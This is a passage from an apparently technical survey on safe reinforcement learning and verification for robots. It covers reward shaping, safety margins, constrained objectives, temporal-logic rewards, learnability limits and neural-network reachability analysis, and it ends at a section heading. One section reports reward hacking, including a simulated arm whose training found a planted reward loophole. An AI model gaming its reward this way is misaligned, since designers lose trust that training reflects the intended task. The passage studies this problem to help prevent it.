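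The invariance is also easy to lose. Behboudian and colleagues showed that a 2015 method can change the optimum. The method learns its potential from arbitrary advice during training and lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Its inventors claimed that starting the potential at zero would preserve the optimum, but the term left after the shaping terms cancel is the current potential, which is no longer zero by then and differs between actions. The method Behboudian and colleagues propose instead uses the advice to bias the policy early in training and fades the bias to zero.

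Preserving the optimum can also slow learning. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three invariant methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus with no guarantee. The researchers also proved that the potential form is sufficient but not necessary for preserving the optimum. Their own method, which alters a bonus only where it would change which action is best, beat the plain bonus.

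Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence on robots in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, with hints about body height, upright posture and joint angles given either directly or in potential form. The potential form sped up learning only marginally, but it was easier to tune because the results changed little when the weights varied from a tenth to ten times their nominal values. When the hints were given directly with large weights, the policy satisfied them but ran worse. The posture hint worsened running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

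Jeon and colleagues had to drop γ from the shaping term to keep training stable, so they lost the strict guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel completely, and the remainder is equivalent to rewarding Φ directly at 1 − γ of its weight. Their discount factor was 0.99, so shaping could still change the optimal policy, but with only 1 per cent of the weight of a direct reward.

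### Moving the optimum on purpose

A contact penalty is zero whether the robot is 1 mm or 1 m from an obstacle. If the reward also penalises time, the optimal path is the shortest one that avoids contact, and it passes very close to the obstacle. To make the robot keep a margin, the designer has to change which path is optimal.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, did this with a simulated robot arm that has to reach around two pillars. The policy received no information about the pillars, and could learn their usual position only through the reward. Hao added a penalty that starts 8 cm from a pillar and grows towards its surface:

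1.5 × ((0.08 − c)/0.08)² per step, where c is the clearance in metres.

Despite its name, an artificial potential field used like this is not potential-based shaping. The robot pays for every step it spends near a pillar, and nothing cancels when it leaves. All policies trained with pillars 3 cm in radius. Hao then tested them with thicker pillars and counted the runs that reached the goal without contact:

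| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success at 3 cm | At 4 cm | At 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 and field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 or 50 had little effect, while the field produced a margin in all 30 training runs. Without the field, even a policy that could see the pillars kept colliding. The margin made the path about 19 per cent longer, and the arm missed more of the most distant goals. Doubling the field's weight stopped three of ten training runs from learning the task.

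The setting favours the field somewhat, because the simulated arm could pass through a pillar with a penalty of only 0.2 points per step. Hao chose this because, when contact ended the run, policies without the field collided every time. They probably did so because the arm also loses points for every step away from its goal, so an early crash stops the losses, as it does for the cart. The simulation also ignored collisions by the rest of the arm.

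The margin is an average from trials, and the arm still hit the thickest pillars in 5.3 per cent of runs. Even so, a wider margin should make a later proof easier. If a verifier's over-approximation is 2 cm too wide, it cannot prove that a path 9.6 mm from a pillar is safe, even if it is, but it may well be able to for a path 47.9 mm away.

Hao's field depends only on position, so it would treat a parked cart and one approaching at 3 m/s alike. A barrier function can account for speed, because it measures how much room the robot has before it leaves the safe set. For the cart, a natural choice is h = d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after full braking. In the earlier example, where the cart accelerates for one period when it should brake, h falls from 0.3 m to −0.12 m, so a penalty on low or negative h applies well before contact. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov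 and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) distinguishes methods by where they use such a function. A large enough gain elsewhere can offset the function's effect when it is a term in the reward, but not when it is part of a filter that corrects commands at run time.

### Budgets for expected cost

Some designers would rather state an acceptable failure rate than guess a penalty. They can use a constrained Markov decision process, which has a cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for each contact. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a set limit.

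With a budget of 0.5 per cent for the chance of contact, the best mixture of the two cart policies is to toss a coin before each run and drive fast on heads. This exactly meets the budget and cuts the average time from 9 s to 6.5 s. However, the mixed policy violates □clear, and a person in front of the cart on a fast run faces twice the budgeted risk.

No penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy. With a penalty below 500, it is best always to drive fast, and with one above 500, always to drive slowly. At exactly 500 both policies return −9, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always driving fast, which breaks the budget. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a non-zero risk budget. The problem also affects the common Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during training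 until the measured cost meets the budget. They can find the right penalty and still end with a policy that exceeds the budget. In practice, simple penalties may do just as well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalty methods outperformed constrained policy optimisation, a well-known constrained algorithm.

An expected cost also doesn't show where or when failures happen. If the average is over starting positions, a cart that always crashes from one position in 200 meets a budget of 0.5 per cent. If the designer discounts the cost like the reward, contacts 30 s into the run keep only 5 per cent of their weight, so the same budget allows them in one run out of ten. A budget of zero avoids both problems as long as every starting position can occur, because any chance of contact then makes the expected cost positive. However, a finite number of trials cannot establish that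 an expected cost is exactly zero.

A limit on contacts does not create a margin either. Hao notes that the constraint includes clearance only if the designer builds it into the cost, but did not test such a combination.

### Requirements that no reward expresses

All the rewards so far are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, whatever numbers the designer picks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is allowed.

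Suppose a robot has to pass two pillars on the same side, either both on the left or both on the right. Between the pillars it returns to the middle of the corridor, so its state does not show which side it took, and the reward at the second pillar cannot depend on it. Call the rewards for passing the first and second pillars on the left L₁ and L₂, and on the right R₁ and R₂. For both acceptable paths to be better than the mixed ones, L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be larger than L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible, because the two acceptable paths together earn L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two mixed ones.

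Designers can fix this by adding memory to the state, in this case a record of the first side. The state of an automaton built from a temporal-logic formula can serve as that memory. For a finite environment with known transitions, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that works in one building may need redesigning for another.

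Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask for more than the right optimum. They want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. They prove that if a single reward can rank policies by several objectives at once, then a fixed weighted sum of those objectives gives the same ranking. This excludes a very natural safety requirement, to keep the risk within a limit first and be fast second. Take a limit of 0.5 per cent and three policies:

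| Policy | Time | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 s | 0.4% |
| B | 5 s | 0.6% |
| C | 7 s | 0.1% |

A should rank above B because B breaks the limit. With 1 point per second and a penalty P, this requires 0.002P > 1, so P must be more than 500. A should also rank above C, because both respect the limit and A is faster. This requires 0.003P < 1, so P must be less than 333, and therefore no single penalty gives both rankings.

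Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can express this caution for all possible runs. They also consider instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the robot could do, even if it never does it. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which the robot can get back to the start and write a reward accordingly, but no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

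These limits are narrower than they may sound. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. Special algorithms exist for many of the excluded objectives, and some methods score a run by its worst moment instead of by its summed rewards. In practice, a reward can have a safe optimum and still rank imperfect policies badly.

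### Locating the fault when a trained robot breaks the rule

A trained robot may violate its specification because the reward was wrong, because training did not find an optimal policy, or because the environment differs from the one it trained in. Each cause has a different remedy, so it is worth identifying the cause.

Designers can test the reward by comparing the trained policy's return with that of a policy that satisfies the specification, even a clumsy one. If the safe policy has the lower return, the reward favours the violation, and further training is more likely to reinforce it than to remove it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of a training pipeline for humanoid robots, cites evidence that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour.

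*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, one where the reward favours the wrong behaviour and needs revising, and one where the training environment has a gap or bug that needs fixing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm with a planted loophole, a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps. Random movements rarely trigger the bonus, but the learning algorithm consistently found the loophole once a legitimate target happened to lie inside the region. A few hundred early training runs without reward hacking are therefore poor evidence that a reward has no loopholes.

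The same problem can affect other parts of the pipeline. *Beyond Reward Hacking* extends the analysis to the thresholds that decide when training moves on to harder tasks, to evaluation statistics and to the reference motions that a robot imitates. Evaluation statistics can mislead, for example, when a robot succeeds despite collisions. Hao's arm could pass through the pillars, so its plain success rate stayed near 100 per cent even for policies that collided in 80 per cent of runs.

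If the safe policy has the higher return, the reward ranks the two correctly and the fault lies in the training. This happens easily when the penalty is barely large enough. At P = 501 the slow cart returns −9 and the fast one −9.01, so a learning algorithm that comes within 0.01 of the optimum may still produce a cart that hits the obstacle in 1 per cent of runs. At P = 5,000 the fast cart returns −54, and the difference is much harder to miss. It therefore makes sense to set the penalty well above the threshold, but not so high that it disrupts learning. Results also vary between training runs with the same settings. Without the field, 21 of Hao's 30 runs had stopped colliding by the end of training.

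A verifier that checks the trained network against the formula can detect both kinds of fault, because its result does not depend on how the policy was trained. However, it will miss any difference between the model and the real surroundings. When Hao made the pillars only 5 mm thicker than in training, the safe success rate of the policies without the field fell from 92.5 to 69.3 per cent, although neither the reward nor the networks had changed. As with the cart's braking strength, a proof would cover the thicker pillars only if the model included the whole range of radii, and the policy would need enough clearance to pass for all of them.

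## Training a robot directly on a temporal-logic requirement

If a designer has written the requirement as a formula, software can derive a reward from it, so the designer does not have to invent one by hand. The usual method, described by Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, is to translate the formula into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the MDP, reward the automaton's accepting states, and give the result to an ordinary learning algorithm. This often works well in practice. However, the policy with the highest return is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and for most formulas no learning algorithm can determine when it has enough data to stop.

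### Running the automaton alongside the robot

The cart's requirement is □clear ∧ ◇□docked. The docking part is awkward for an automaton, since no finite stretch of a run reveals whether the cart will stay docked for good. Designers therefore use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess at first but must follow fixed rules after its guess. Three states are enough for the cart:

- *Waiting* is the initial state. The automaton stays there while the label contains *clear*, and moves to *failed* on contact.
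- *Committed* is the accepting state. The automaton stays there while the label contains both *clear* and *docked*, and otherwise moves to *failed*.
- *Failed* is permanent.

The guess is a jump from *waiting* to *committed*, which can happen at any time. The policy chooses when to jump, so "commit" becomes an extra action alongside the accelerations.

Each state of the product MDP pairs a state of the robot with a state of the automaton, as Hau and Abate (2026) set out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. From (d = 2, v = 1, *waiting*), full braking for one step leads to (1.91, 0.8, *waiting*). Committing changes only the automaton's state, which gives (2, 1, *committed*). The automaton will then move to *failed*, because the next label will not contain *docked*.

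The cart now gets a reward of 1 − γ for each step in *committed* and nothing elsewhere. If it commits at step n and stays docked, its discounted rewards add up to γⁿ. If it never docks, or touches the obstacle first, it gets nothing.

The learning algorithm receives the automaton's state as an input along with d and v, and the robot keeps running the automaton after training. The policy needs no other memory. The product can have many states, but Hau and Abate's software computes them only when it needs them.

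Researchers took some time to settle on this kind of automaton. Manganaris and colleagues trace the approach to a 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, who used Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance condition. Hahn and colleagues later found MDPs in which no reward based on that condition makes the right policy optimal. Deterministic Büchi automata are simpler but cannot express every formula. Automata that guess without restriction don't work either, because a good guess might depend on future events.

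### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks the run and outputs a reward at each step, which can depend on the machine's state as well as the robot's latest transition. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the goal is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, a reward without memory cannot express this task, because a car that never visits the station and one that visits it once behave the same way in all but a few steps, and so have the same average. A reward machine for the task needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state. Pairing the machine's state with the car's, as in the product above, makes the reward Markov again.

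These rewards are sparse, since the cart earns nothing until it docks. Potential-based shaping on the machine's state can help without changing which policy is optimal. Manganaris and colleagues report that Bagatella and colleagues extended shaping methods from reward machines to automata for infinite runs, with success on several robot manipulation and locomotion tasks.

Hau and Abate's algorithm learns a model. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities, updates it after every step, and plans by searching a tree of simulated futures. It abandons a branch as soon as the automaton enters a trap such as *failed*, since nothing that follows can satisfy the formula. In their experiments, the algorithm satisfied formulas more often, and from fewer samples, than methods that learn without a model. They also used the model to reduce violations during training,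 which matters if the training is on a real robot.

### Why a fixed discount can pick the wrong policy

Consider the patrol, □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂, with a reward of 1 each time the automaton returns to its accepting state. The robot can choose between three routes:

| Route | Steps per circuit | Risk of getting stuck for good | Chance of satisfying the formula | Discounted return (γ = 0.99) | Average reward per step |
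|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 20 | 0.1% on every circuit | 0% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ramp | 20 | 10%, on the first circuit only | 90% | 4.0 | 0.045 |
| Corridor | 40 | None | 100% | 2.0 | 0.025 |

A robot that keeps using the stairs will eventually get stuck, so it has no chance of patrolling forever. Yet using the stairs gives the highest discounted return, because the robot completes about 1,000 circuits before it gets stuck, and the rewards it misses after that are discounted to almost nothing.

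A discount factor above 0.99995 would make the corridor score higher than the stairs. But if the risk on the stairs were one in a million per circuit, the factor would have to exceed 0.99999995, and the designer doesn't know the risk in advance. No discount factor makes the corridor score higher than the ramp, because the robot is rewarded for each circuit and the ramp is twice as fast.

Bozkurt and colleagues, whose method Alur and colleagues review, fix the counting problem with two discount factors. The robot earns 1 − γ₁ each time it visits an accepting state. Each of these visits discounts later rewards by γ₁, and every other step discounts them by γ₂, which is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, a run with infinitely many accepting visits would earn (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1, however far apart the visits were. With both factors close enough to 1, the best policy for this reward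 is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close they must be still depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues show that a better-designed reward machine cannot remove this dependence. Even for "eventually reach the goal", they construct a small MDP where, for any discounted reward machine, some transition probabilities make the optimal policy the wrong one. In their proof, the right route is certain to reach the goal but is so slow that discounting favours a quicker route with a small risk of never reaching it.

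### What finitely many samples cannot settle

An alternative to using rewards is to try to learn the most reliable policy directly from samples. The standard guarantee for such learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, after a number of samples fixed in advance. That number may depend on δ, ε, the formula and the size of the MDP, but not on the transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't know.

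To prove that such algorithms exist only for finite-horizon formulas, Yang and colleagues use two MDPs that differ in one detail. The MDPs can be pictured as a robot at a panel with two buttons. Most presses do nothing, but each press of the good button has probability p of opening the way to the charger, and each press of the other has the same probability of locking the robot in permanently. The good button is on the left in one MDP and on the right in the other. The requirement is to reach the charger eventually, which a robot that keeps pressing the good button does with probability 1.

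Until a press has an effect, the two MDPs look identical. The chance that N presses produce an effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses tell the buttons apart about 1 per cent of the time. In the other 99 per cent the algorithm has to guess, so in at least one of the two MDPs it returns a good policy no more than about 50.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues show that a failure probability of δ requires at least

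log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number the algorithm settles on, a small enough p will defeat it.

The same two MDPs work for the safety requirement "never get locked in". Yang and colleagues extend them to every other formula without a finite horizon by relabelling the states. Each such formula has some repeating behaviour whose verdict a later event can always reverse. For example, a cart that has stayed clear of the obstacle for a year can still hit it. In the relabelled MDPs, pressing the buttons without effect produces this behaviour.

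A deadline removes the difficulty, but the resulting guarantee is not always useful. If the robot has to reach the charger within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only 0.01 per cent of the time. Every policy is therefore within 0.01 percentage points of the best, and the guarantee holds even if the robot has learned nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms. On the two-button problem, the algorithm whose results they plot became reliable with enough samples, but needed many more as p shrank from 0.1 to 0.001. The others behaved similarly. A user who doesn't know p cannot tell how far training has progressed.

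In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. They attribute this to a lack of robustness, meaning that a tiny change in the transition probabilities can turn the best policy into the worst. Suppose one way of holding the cart near the obstacle carries no risk of contact, and another carries a one-in-a-million risk per step. The first satisfies □clear with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. At ten steps a second, the second would run for 28 hours on average before contact, so a ten-minute trial of it would show no contact 99.4 per cent of the time. Discounted returns are robust in this sense, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them.

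These results limit the guarantees that can hold in every possible environment for an algorithm that learns only from samples. Learning may still succeed in a particular environment. If the designer knows the transition probabilities of a finite model, standard algorithms can compute the best policy for any LTL formula.

### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

The simplest way around this problem is to set a fixed deadline, which turns any requirement into a finite-horizon one. The probability of meeting the requirement then depends on the deadline's length. The riskier cart above has a 99.4 per cent probability of staying clear for ten minutes, but only 75 per cent for an eight-hour shift. A deadline can also make different requirements equivalent. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that in the usual logic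 for finite runs, □◇docked and ◇□docked both mean only that the cart is docked at the last step. If the cart must stay docked for a minute, the formula has to state this separately.

PAC learning becomes possible if the designer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If an action is tried 4,603 times without producing a particular outcome, the designer can rule that outcome out with 99 per cent confidence. With a bound of one in a million, this takes 4.6 million tries.

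In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that guesses the minimum probability instead of requiring a known bound on it. The algorithm assumes a minimum of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and tightens its error tolerance at the same rate. They proved that, with probability 1, it returns only optimal policies from some finite stage on. The user cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown probabilities. The worst-case bound on the stage is also very large, at about 193 for ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths.

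In practice the algorithm did far better. On nine standard benchmarks, none of which involved a robot, the policy typically settled by the second stage. On one of these, a problem about processes that share resources, the algorithm found the best policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16.

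For a physical robot, a lower bound on the probability of rare events is hard to defend, but it may be easier to say which events are possible. Palasamudram and colleagues note that, in a finite model, knowing which events are possible is enough to determine the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. For the cart, one would need to know whether the brakes can fail, but not how often.

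**Discounted LTL** keeps the syntax of LTL but gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ, ◇p scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, □p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. Distant events hardly affect the score. With λ = 0.99, everything after step 459 changes it by at most 0.01, so an algorithm can ignore those steps. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that PAC learning is possible. They also show that if all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine can be built whose discounted return equals the score, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the task. With different factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

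Under discounted LTL, a late failure may not lower the overall score. For ◇docked ∧ □clear with λ = 0.99, the overall score is the lower of the scores for docking and staying clear. A cart that docks at step 40 and never touches the obstacle scores 0.67 for docking and 1 for staying clear, so 0.67 overall. If it instead hits the obstacle at step 200, its score for staying clear drops to 0.87, but its overall score is still 0.67. Discounted LTL therefore suits requirements where sooner is better, but it is a poor choice for a rule against collisions.

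**Average reward.** In the patrol table, the average reward correctly ranks the stairs last but still ranks the fast ramp above the reliable corridor. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves this with a reward machine that gives 1 for every step the robot spends in a loop that satisfies the formula, however long the loop is. The averages are then 0 for the stairs, 0.9 for the ramp and 1 for the corridor, equal to each route's probability of satisfying the formula. The machine doesn't need the transition probabilities. It records which transitions have occurred and revises its list of good loops when a new transition occurs.

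This translation preserves optimal policies for every LTL formula, but the machine can be exponentially large unless the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible. Learning also succeeds only in the limit. The algorithm solves discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its policies are optimal from some k onward, but again nobody can say which k.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) presents a method for a subclass of formulas called absolute liveness that learns without a model and avoids the series of discounted problems. A formula is in this subclass if every run that satisfies it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added at the start. The patrol and ◇□docked qualify, but □clear does not, because the added steps could include a collision.

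### From finite models to robots

The average-reward result assumes finitely many states, which the robot observes exactly. A real cart's position and speed vary continuously, and its sensors are noisy. Its policy is also usually a neural network, and ordinary learning algorithms may not find the optimum for one. The automaton therefore gives a robot a well-founded reward and a useful memory, but no guarantee about the trained policy.

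The labels can also be wrong. If a detector reports *docked* too early, the automaton advances and the policy starts the next part of the task before the robot has docked. Manganaris and colleagues mention methods that train with uncertain labels instead of assuming perfect ones.

For long tasks, some researchers use the automaton for planning instead of as a source of rewards. They train a separate policy for each of its transitions, such as "go to office 1", and then search for the best path through the automaton.

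Real robots have also learned from temporal-logic requirements. They include arms, wheeled robots and a four-legged Unitree Go2 that navigated indoors. Many of these systems learned from demonstrations or STL scores rather than from a product MDP.

### Choosing a method by class of property

For a robot that will work for a limited time, adding a deadline to the requirement is usually the best choice, because it makes the requirement testable as well as learnable. The other methods make sense when the task has no natural deadline.

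| Class | Example | Suggested training objective | What learning can promise in a finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | Clear for the next 100 steps | Reward of 1 at the end if the formula holds, no discount, time left as an input | Near-optimal after a known number of samples |
| Safety | □clear | Clear for a whole shift; if that is too short, find out which transitions are possible and compute the safe states | With a deadline, as above; otherwise only as good as the knowledge of the transitions |
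| Guarantee | ◇docked | A deadline, or discounted LTL if faster docking is better | Near-optimal for the changed objective |
| Recurrence | □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ | A maximum gap between visits over a shift, or average reward | With average reward, optimal only in the limit |
| Persistence | ◇□docked | Docked by a deadline and until the end of the shift, or average reward | With average reward, optimal only in the limit |

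A requirement that mixes classes is as hard to learn as its hardest part, so every part needs a deadline. For the cart, one could require that it stay clear of the obstacle for the whole eight-hour shift, dock within 100 steps and remain docked until the shift ends. This is a finite-horizon formula over 288,000 steps. Training can still be slow because the number of samples needed grows with the horizon. A policy within 1 per cent of the best may also still hit the obstacle in one shift out of a hundred.

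## Computing every state a network-controlled robot can reach

A requirement with a deadline, such as "stay clear of the obstacle for 10 s", can be proved directly by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at each moment, from every permitted start. If this set never touches the obstacle, no run does. If it lies entirely inside the docking region at the deadline, every run has docked by then. In practice the verifier computes an over-approximation, and the proof fails if this is too much larger than the true set.

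### Bounding a network over a box of inputs

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. The most common is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier has to bound the network's output over a box of inputs, in which each input can lie anywhere between two limits.

Suppose a robot is x metres to the right of a line it should follow. Its policy has a single neuron, and at each step the robot moves left by half of the neuron's output:

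next x = x − 0.5·ReLU(x).

If x starts between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the next x is 0.5x. The true set after one step is therefore [0, 0.5].

The simplest way to bound such a formula is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity with its range. Here x lies in [0, 1] and 0.5·ReLU(x) in [0, 0.5], so the difference lies in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]. This bound is valid but three times as wide as the true range. To reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

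Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each quantity as a function of x for as long as possible. When x cannot be negative, the software replaces ReLU(x) with x and simplifies the formula to 0.5x before substituting any numbers. This gives the exact set, [0, 0.5].

A neuron is harder to handle when its input can have either sign. If the robot may start anywhere from −0.5 to 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. For linear bounds, the software encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for an input between a and b, with a < 0 < b:

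αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, the upper line is (2x + 1)/3. The robot's formula subtracts the ReLU, so this upper line gives the lower bound on the next state:

next x ≥ x − (2x + 1)/6 = (4x − 1)/6 ≥ −0.5.

The lower line gives the upper bound, next x ≤ (1 − 0.5α)x, which is at most 1 if α = 0 and at most 0.5 if α = 1. Choosing α = 1 gives the interval [−0.5, 0.5], which is again exact. Verifiers search for good values of α automatically.

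In a network with many layers, the software works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with whichever of its two lines keeps the bound valid. It then substitutes the sums from the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The last step is easy because the minimum of a linear function over a box is always at a corner. The software needs the range of a neuron's input before it can draw that neuron's lines, and it finds this range by applying the same procedure to the layers before the neuron.

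Li and colleagues note that a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training. They also give linear bounds for sines, products and many other operations, so an engineer can put a plant's discrete-time equations through the same calculation as the policy.

### Splitting the box

Linear bounds are not always tight enough. Take a network with two neurons that turns a signal x between −1 and 1 into a throttle setting:

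throttle = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true throttle setting ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5], and the best linear bounds give [−0.125, 1.125]. If the throttle must never exceed 1.1, both methods return "unknown" even though it never does.

Splitting the range at x = 0 makes the linear bounds tight enough to prove the requirement. For negative x, the second neuron is always off, and the bounds are [0, 0.5]. For positive x, the first neuron always passes its input on unchanged, and the bounds are [0.5, 1]. Together they give exactly [0, 1].

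Branch and bound automates this. The verifier bounds the whole box and, if the result is inconclusive, cuts the box in two and bounds each half. It discards the pieces it has proved and keeps cutting the others. It can cut the longest side or the side along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, also searches for counterexamples, both before computing any bounds and within the pieces. If it runs out of time before resolving every piece, it returns "unknown".

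Splitting the input box into smaller pieces works well when there are few inputs. Halving every side produces 64 pieces for a robot with six state variables and 4,096 for one with twelve. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the number of pieces would have 925 digits. For large networks, verifiers therefore often split on a neuron instead. They handle positive and negative inputs to the neuron as separate cases, and the ReLU is a straight line in each.

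Even so, 30 undecided neurons have about a billion combinations of on and off. Sasaki and colleagues point out that deciding exactly whether some input in the box produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out can take exponentially long in the worst case. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with an input for each true-or-false variable and an output that reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always settle such networks quickly could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. One set of test problems consists of 100 such networks with known answers, so it is also useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

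### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, a yearly contest, tests verifiers on networks without a plant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tools and 25 benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and one for the stability of a simulated quadrotor has 275. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because some tasks for the largest network let only a single pixel vary, which makes the box of inputs tiny.

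The next contest gives a better idea of what the tools can solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. For two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, it settled 80 per cent of the tasks.

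Progress has been especially clear on small networks. One benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The contest also shows that a program can give wrong verdicts even if its method is sound. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Rounding errors in a verifier's arithmetic can also cause wrong verdicts.

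### Adding the plant

To follow the closed loop over many decisions in a row, a tool alternates between the network and the plant:

1. It takes the set of states possible at the moment when the policy reads its sensors.
2. It bounds the commands that the network can give for those states.
3. It integrates the plant's equations over one control period, for all of those states and commands at once.
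4. It checks the result against the specification and uses the set at the end of the period to start the next round.

For the third step, several tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that is certain to contain everything the polynomial leaves out. For the cart, the polynomial is exact. If the cart starts a period at distance d and speed v and holds the command u, its distance after t seconds is

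d − vt − ut²/2.

For a car with air drag, the polynomial is only approximate, so the tool has to verify that the interval is wide enough to cover the error.

The result covers the whole period, not only its end, so it also detects collisions between steps. For the cart that goes 1.5 mm into the obstacle and backs out within one period, the polynomial's range over that period includes −1.5 mm.

The shape of the sets also matters. Suppose the policy slows the cart as it approaches, so that after 3 s its state lies on a line from 0.5 m away at 0.2 m/s to 2 m away at 1.5 m/s. The cart can stop in time from every point on this line. But the smallest box around the line also includes the state 0.5 m away at 1.5 m/s, from which the cart needs 0.56 m to stop. A tool that stores only the box would then report a collision that could not happen in a real run.

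Tools therefore use shapes that preserve the relation between distance and speed. CORA, for example, uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in a few shared variables and can have curved edges. The relation between the state and the command matters just as much, as in the line-following example. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, symbolically combines the network's linear bounds with the plant's Taylor models, so both still refer to the same starting state.

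### Why errors grow from step to step

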